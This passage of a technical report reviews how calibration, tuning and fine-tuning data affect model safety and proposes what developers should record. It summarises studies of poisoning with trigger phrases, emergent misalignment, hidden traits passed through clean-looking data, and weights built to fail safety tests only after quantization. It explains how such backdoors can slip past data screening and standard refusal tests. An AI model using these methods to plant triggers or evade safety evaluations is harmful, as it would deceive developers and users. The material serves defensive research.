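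In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested 876 harmful prompts on four models with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and an answer under others. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made their Llama-based models more harmful on average, but had no clear effect on their Mistral-based models.

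Testing each request only once can make a model look safer than it is. A model that answers a harmful request 10% of the time will usually refuse it in a single test, but someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. At temperatures above 0, the developer should collect several replies to each request and report both the average refusal rate and the share of requests that the model answered at least once. The statistical test should still treat each request, not each reply, as one observation.

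### Isolating the effect of the data

The tests described so far show whether a transformation changed a model's refusals. To find out whether the choice of data caused the change, a developer has to make several transformed copies that differ only in their data. For calibration, the copies should share the same original model, method, software, bit-width or sparsity, group size and number of tokens, as well as the same chat formatting unless its effect is being tested.

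Each kind of calibration text needs several random samples. Kaya's control experiments replaced the real 4-bit rounding errors with random errors of the same size, either by shuffling them within each group of weights or by drawing new ones. Six such copies of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts between 7.3 points less often and 6.5 points more often than the original, with an average change of about 1 point. A new sample of calibration text also produces a new pattern of rounding errors, so models calibrated on two samples from the same source might have compliance rates that differ by several points by chance.

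The comparison should also include a copy made without calibration data. For GPTQ and AWQ, that copy should use plain rounding. GPTQ reduces to plain rounding if it treats all inputs as unrelated, because it then makes no corrections, and AWQ does so when every scale is 1. For Wanda, the copy should use magnitude pruning within each row, which is what Wanda does when all input norms are equal. These are the right baselines because they remove only the information that comes from the calibration texts.

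Suppose a developer quantizes a model that refuses 92% of harmful requests and gets these invented results:

| Calibration text | Refusal rate in each draw, % | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rounding) | 80 | 80 |
| Web text | 84, 88, 81, 87, 85 | 85 |
| Web text with some refusals | 88, 91, 86, 90, 90 | 89 |

The average scores for the two kinds of text differ by 4 points, with a 95% margin of about 3.5, so the added refusals probably helped. A developer who made only one copy of each might have got 88 for web text and 86 for the mixture and concluded the opposite. If the five copies all answered the same 200 requests, their answers are not 1,000 independent tests. Here each copy counts as one observation, and the margin of error is calculated from the spread between copies.

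What the result means depends on the baseline, plain rounding. Plain rounding scored 80%, so both kinds of text protected refusals by comparison. If it had scored 90%, calibrating on web text would have looked harmful, and the added refusals would only have undone the harm. Plain rounding gives the same copy every time, so the developer can't average out the effect of chance by repeating it. Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, like Kaya's, would give a rough idea of how much chance matters.

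Kaya compared quantization methods, including plain rounding and AWQ, at the same number of bits and group size. Plain rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points, while AWQ left it almost unchanged. But AWQ changes the scaling as well as adding calibration text, and Kaya did not vary that text, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiment comes closer to the full design, because it varied only the calibration text and also included magnitude pruning, which uses none. On plain requests to Llama 2, the attack success rate was 60% with magnitude pruning and 17% with either calibration set. Using calibration text therefore seems to have mattered far more than the choice of text, at least without adversarial suffixes. However, the experiment lacked repetition because it used only one calibration set of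 each kind.

The same approach works for other transformations, with different baselines. For a tuned merge, the baseline is a merge of the same parents with coefficients fixed in advance. For retraining, one baseline is the compressed model before training, and another is a copy trained on the same questions with the model's own answers, the control that Fraser and colleagues used. Training involves chance, so each version needs to be trained several times with different random seeds.

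## How much scrutiny each data choice deserves, and what to record

The most reliable way to learn what a data choice does is to make several copies of a model that differ only in the data used to make them. Few developers can do this for every choice, so they need a rule for deciding which data to check closely. Fine-tuning data is the obvious standard of comparison, because researchers have spent several years studying the harm it can do.

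### How little fine-tuning data can undo safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on several kinds of data. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies with the worst rating.

| Training data | GPT-3.5: before | GPT-3.5: after | Llama 2: before | Llama 2: after |
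|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 10 harmless examples of total obedience | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

*The obedience row gives the highest rate over several lengths of training. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt.*

Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples contained no toxic text, and many developers have used Alpaca and Dolly in good faith.

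Two of these figures, Llama 2's 0.3% and 50.0%, exactly match those for the unquantized control in the quantization study by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues may have taken the numbers from this earlier work instead of running the control themselves. If so, the control used different test requests and a different judge from the rest of their study, which makes it weaker evidence that fine-tuning alone caused most of the harm they measured.

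A few bad examples can matter as much in a large dataset as in a small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught the model to print gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

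The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They didn't test whether the pretraining triggers would survive later safety training.

### Harm that a refusal test does not measure

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as advice to have a husband killed, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model.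 Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who measured only refusals could have approved the models.

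The effect is less common than these figures suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. They also point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions chosen for their interesting results, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%.

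Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the task, on average, by the last checkpoint that showed no significant loss of alignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because their Qwen model was still improving at the task after misalignment appeared.

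Early stopping seems worth trying, but it is not a full safeguard. A checkpoint counted as safe if 720 replies showed no significant difference, a test that could miss a small loss of safety. Under adversarial prompts, one of the two most affected models behaved much the same with or without early stopping.

Researchers also disagree about why narrow training data has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations: a hidden "persona" in the model, the intent that the data implies, and the training process. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misalignment to individual training examples and found that the most influential ones differed between model families and sizes. A dataset that did little harm to one model may therefore need to be tested again with another.

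### When clean data hides the problem or makes it worse

A developer who is unsure about some data may mix in more good data, which often helps. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safe examples to the Alpaca dataset, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on it fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 safe examples, the rate was 22.1%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

But an improved test score can be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after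 the insecure code didn't remove this behaviour either.

Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen subliminal learning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier number-list experiments. A teacher model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

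Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the trait by adding a contribution from the task (continuing a list) to one from the trigger (the name):

*poisoned lists: task + trigger = 1*

*clean lists: task = 0*

The poisoned lists determine only the combined effect of the task and the trigger name, and in this model training tends to attribute the trait to the task. The trait then stays hidden when someone asks an ordinary question about another subject, because the question doesn't involve the task. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't produce the trait, so training attributes all of it to the name, which then has an effect in any conversation.

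The team found the same pattern with more worrying data. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, under a system prompt that requested the cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, about the same as for the untrained model. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean and used a normal prompt.

These results are a problem for anyone who screens a new dataset by training a trial model on it alone. The trial model could look harmless, but the same examples could still create a trigger once the developer adds them to a larger corpus. The effect occurred only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and unrelated instructions didn't produce it on their own.

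### How companies screen fine-tuning data

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common defences: filtering the dataset, testing the fine-tuned model, and moderating its replies after deployment. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have automated the first two.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training. Before training, software scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much harmful content. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful replies exceed a set rate. Customers can't change the thresholds.

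OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes post-training tests in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, and advises customers to run their own tests. OpenAI also screens the training file. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer complained that this screen had blocked a file that passed the company's public moderation tool. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users.

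These checks look for harmful content, so they can miss data that weakens safety without being overtly harmful. Qi and colleagues tested 2023 moderation tools on 100 harmful examples, and OpenAI's flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 but none of the ten obedience examples. Better classifiers can catch the harmful examples that OpenAI's tool missed, but they can't do much about Alpaca, which contains little to flag. Microsoft's four categories also don't cover insecure code.

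The checks also apply only on the companies' own services. Someone who fine-tunes, quantizes or merges downloaded weights on their own computer need not screen anything. The scrutiny given to fine-tuning data therefore ranges from two automatic checks to none.

### Checking all auxiliary data like fine-tuning data

One possible rule is to give every calibration set, tuning set and distillation corpus the same checks as fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues come closest to this view, writing that the datasets used in quantization "should be carefully scrutinized" because harmful samples in them can cause a dramatic loss of safety.

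The best argument for a uniform rule is that the categories are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues blurred them, and some methods, such as Q-realign, train on what they call calibration data. The same file can also serve both purposes, as NVIDIA's fine-tuning data did, so a fault in it could reach the model twice. A developer who checks everything doesn't have to work out which category applies.

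Reading a calibration set takes a modest amount of time. At 240 words a minute, a person could finish the customary 128 sequences in 14 hours. NVIDIA's larger set of up to 16.8 million tokens would take about 890 hours, and nobody could read the 136 billion tokens used to distil Nemotron Nano 2.

Reading a random sample of a corpus can miss poisoned examples, especially when the corpus is large. Suppose 250 poisoned examples are enough to plant a trigger, whatever the size of the corpus. A reviewer who reads 1,000 examples at random has an 8% chance of missing all the poisoned ones in a corpus of 100,000, and about a 98% chance in a corpus of 10 million. A reviewer who did find one might not recognize it, since number lists from a teacher model with a hidden trait look like any others.

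A more serious objection is that the usual checks could do harm. A content filter built for fine-tuning data may remove harmful requests even when a refusal follows. In Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiment, such pairs of requests and refusals protected the model when it was attacked. Removing them would make the calibration set look cleaner but protect refusals less well.

Reviewers of training data should look mainly for examples that teach the wrong behaviour. When a calibration set is used only for statistics, the main danger is that it lacks examples that would protect the right behaviour, so reviewers should check whether it includes refusals, the languages that users speak and the correct chat format.

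Many people also can't follow a uniform rule, because someone who downloads a quantized file seldom has its calibration text, and someone who merges two public models seldom has their training data.

### Testing only the finished model

The opposite rule is to ignore the data and test the resulting model. Users see the model's behaviour, not its calibration set. A behavioural test needs no access to the data and can catch a loss of refusals whatever caused it, including rounding noise and faulty software. Running a few hundred harmful and harmless requests takes little compute compared with a distillation run. Reading the data can't replace the test, because Alpaca looks harmless and still weakened the safety of both of Qi's models.

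This rule can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the test leaves out. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples that contained three trigger words and 100 refusals of harmful requests without them. The model gave the worst-rated replies to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with it. Dubiński's models similarly passed the standard questions. No test can try every possible trigger, but a developer who knows the training data can at least write test prompts that resemble it.

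How much scrutiny a dataset deserves depends on how it was used. Gradient training can teach a model to link a trigger to a behaviour, but calibration that only collects statistics cannot. Relying on testing alone is therefore more reasonable for a model quantized with GPTQ than for a distilled student.

The original weights are a separate risk. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) explains that someone can prepare a model's weights so that it passes safety tests before quantization and fails them afterwards. Neither checking the auxiliary data nor testing the original model can rule this out. The developer needs to get the weights from a trustworthy source and test the quantized file itself.

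A developer who relies only on testing also has little idea how to fix a failure. If a distilled model stops refusing harmful requests, the cause could be the teacher, the prompts, the filter or the chat template. Without a record of each, the developer has to guess at the cause and start again.

### Matching scrutiny to use

A third rule is to check data most closely when it trains the model, less closely when it selects between candidates, and least when it only supplies statistics. This rule is based on how the methods work, since only training can teach the model a behaviour shown in the data.

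The measured effects fall in the same order, though they come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable:

| Use of the data | What differed | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten benign or ten directly harmful examples, for Llama 2 quantized with AQLM | 18.5% and 77.4% |
| Selection | The safest and least safe coefficients tested, for Qwen merged with an uncensored parent | 30% and 66% |
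| Statistics only | Refusals or ordinary instructions, for Llama 2 pruned with Wanda | 13% and 24%, with an adversarial suffix |

The selection row shows the largest change a tuning set could have made by choosing between those coefficients. The last row comes from one pair of calibration sets at 50% sparsity. None of these studies calibrated on harmful requests with harmful answers, so the worst case for statistics-only use is still unmeasured.

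This rule puts effort where the danger is greatest, but checking also takes the most work there. A developer can read a calibration set in two days, but can only sample or filter a distillation corpus. A check on one teacher covers every answer it wrote, so for training data most of the practical effort has to go into the things that shaped the whole corpus: the teacher's origin and behaviour, the choice of prompts, and the filter.

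The order also has exceptions that a developer should know about:

- **Calibration that learns by gradient descent.** Q-realign and similar methods belong with training, whatever the software calls their data.
- **Merges with a weak parent.** The tuning set can then decide between a fairly safe model and an unsafe one, and the parent itself needs even closer attention.
- **Severe compression.** At 60% sparsity or about 2 bits, the calibration text can decide which abilities survive, so it deserves more care than it would at 8 bits.

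With these exceptions, matching scrutiny to how the data is used is the most sensible of the three rules, as long as every finished model still gets a refusal test. It also depends more than the others on honest records, because a user can't tell from a 4-bit file whether its maker only calibrated the model or also retrained it.

### What people record today

Disclosure of calibration data varies widely. NVIDIA's technical reports give the number and source of the samples, while the Hugging Face uploader quoted earlier named only part of the text and Kadadekar's audit named none. These cases don't show how common each practice is.

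Some tools already save part of the record. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parents on its model card (the page that describes it) and label the model as a quantized copy, a merge or a fine-tune. MergeKit, a popular merging program, writes the parents, method and coefficients into a configuration file. llama.cpp can store the name of the importance-matrix dataset in the GGUF file.

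A dataset's name and a merge configuration are not a complete record. The name doesn't identify the samples or the chat format, and the configuration doesn't include the questions used to tune the coefficients.

### How far EU rules reach

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and has a section on synthetic data generated by other models. The template therefore covers a provider's distillation corpus. It probably doesn't cover calibration data used only to collect statistics, since no one trains on that data, and the data used to tune a merge is also hard to classify as training data.

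The larger gap is in who has to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, also from July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Few of the transformations described here would come close to the threshold. If the original model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, a third of that computing power would allow about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training for a model of the same size. A run of 136 billion tokens, like the one for Nemotron Nano 2, would be about 4% of the threshold. Calibrating on 128 sequences or averaging two sets of weights would use a negligible fraction.

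The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, includes a form for documenting a model. The form covers training, testing and validation data, so a provider could reasonably list a tuning set there. But much of the form is for regulators, who can request it, and people who download the model may never see it. For most quantized and merged models on public sites, a record will exist only if the person who quantized or merged the model chooses to write one.

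### A record for each transformation

A useful record lets someone else repeat the transformation, or at least work out what to test. It should include the dataset's name and version, the positions of the chosen samples, the random seed, and the chat template the software applied. It should also show whether the software recognized the special markers.

If data is private or its licence forbids copying, the developer can describe it and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but it lets an auditor with access to the file confirm later that they have the right one.

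The same record should contain the test results, including refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests for both the original and the transformed model. It should also give the test sets, software, temperature and attention cache precision used. If the developer used any harmful requests to calibrate or tune the model, the record should list them so that other people don't test on them.

| Transformation | Models to name | Data to record | Settings to record |
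|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Original model and version | Calibration dataset and version, sample positions, seed, sequence length, chat template | Method, bits, group size, software version, any gradient training |
| Pruning | Original model and version | The same details, plus any benchmark used to choose between candidates | Method, sparsity, layers removed |
| Merging | Starting model, every parent and each parent's own base model | Tuning set and version, or "none"; how the score combined its parts | Method, coefficients, number of candidates tried, minimum standards |
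| Recovery training | Original and compressed models, and the model that wrote the answers | Datasets and versions, share of safety data, filters, chat template | Loss, weights trained, number of tokens, seed |
| Distillation | Student; teacher, its base model and later fine-tuning; any model that filtered the answers | Prompt sources and versions, filters, share of safety data, chat template | Loss, who wrote the answers, the teacher's system prompt or steering, seed |
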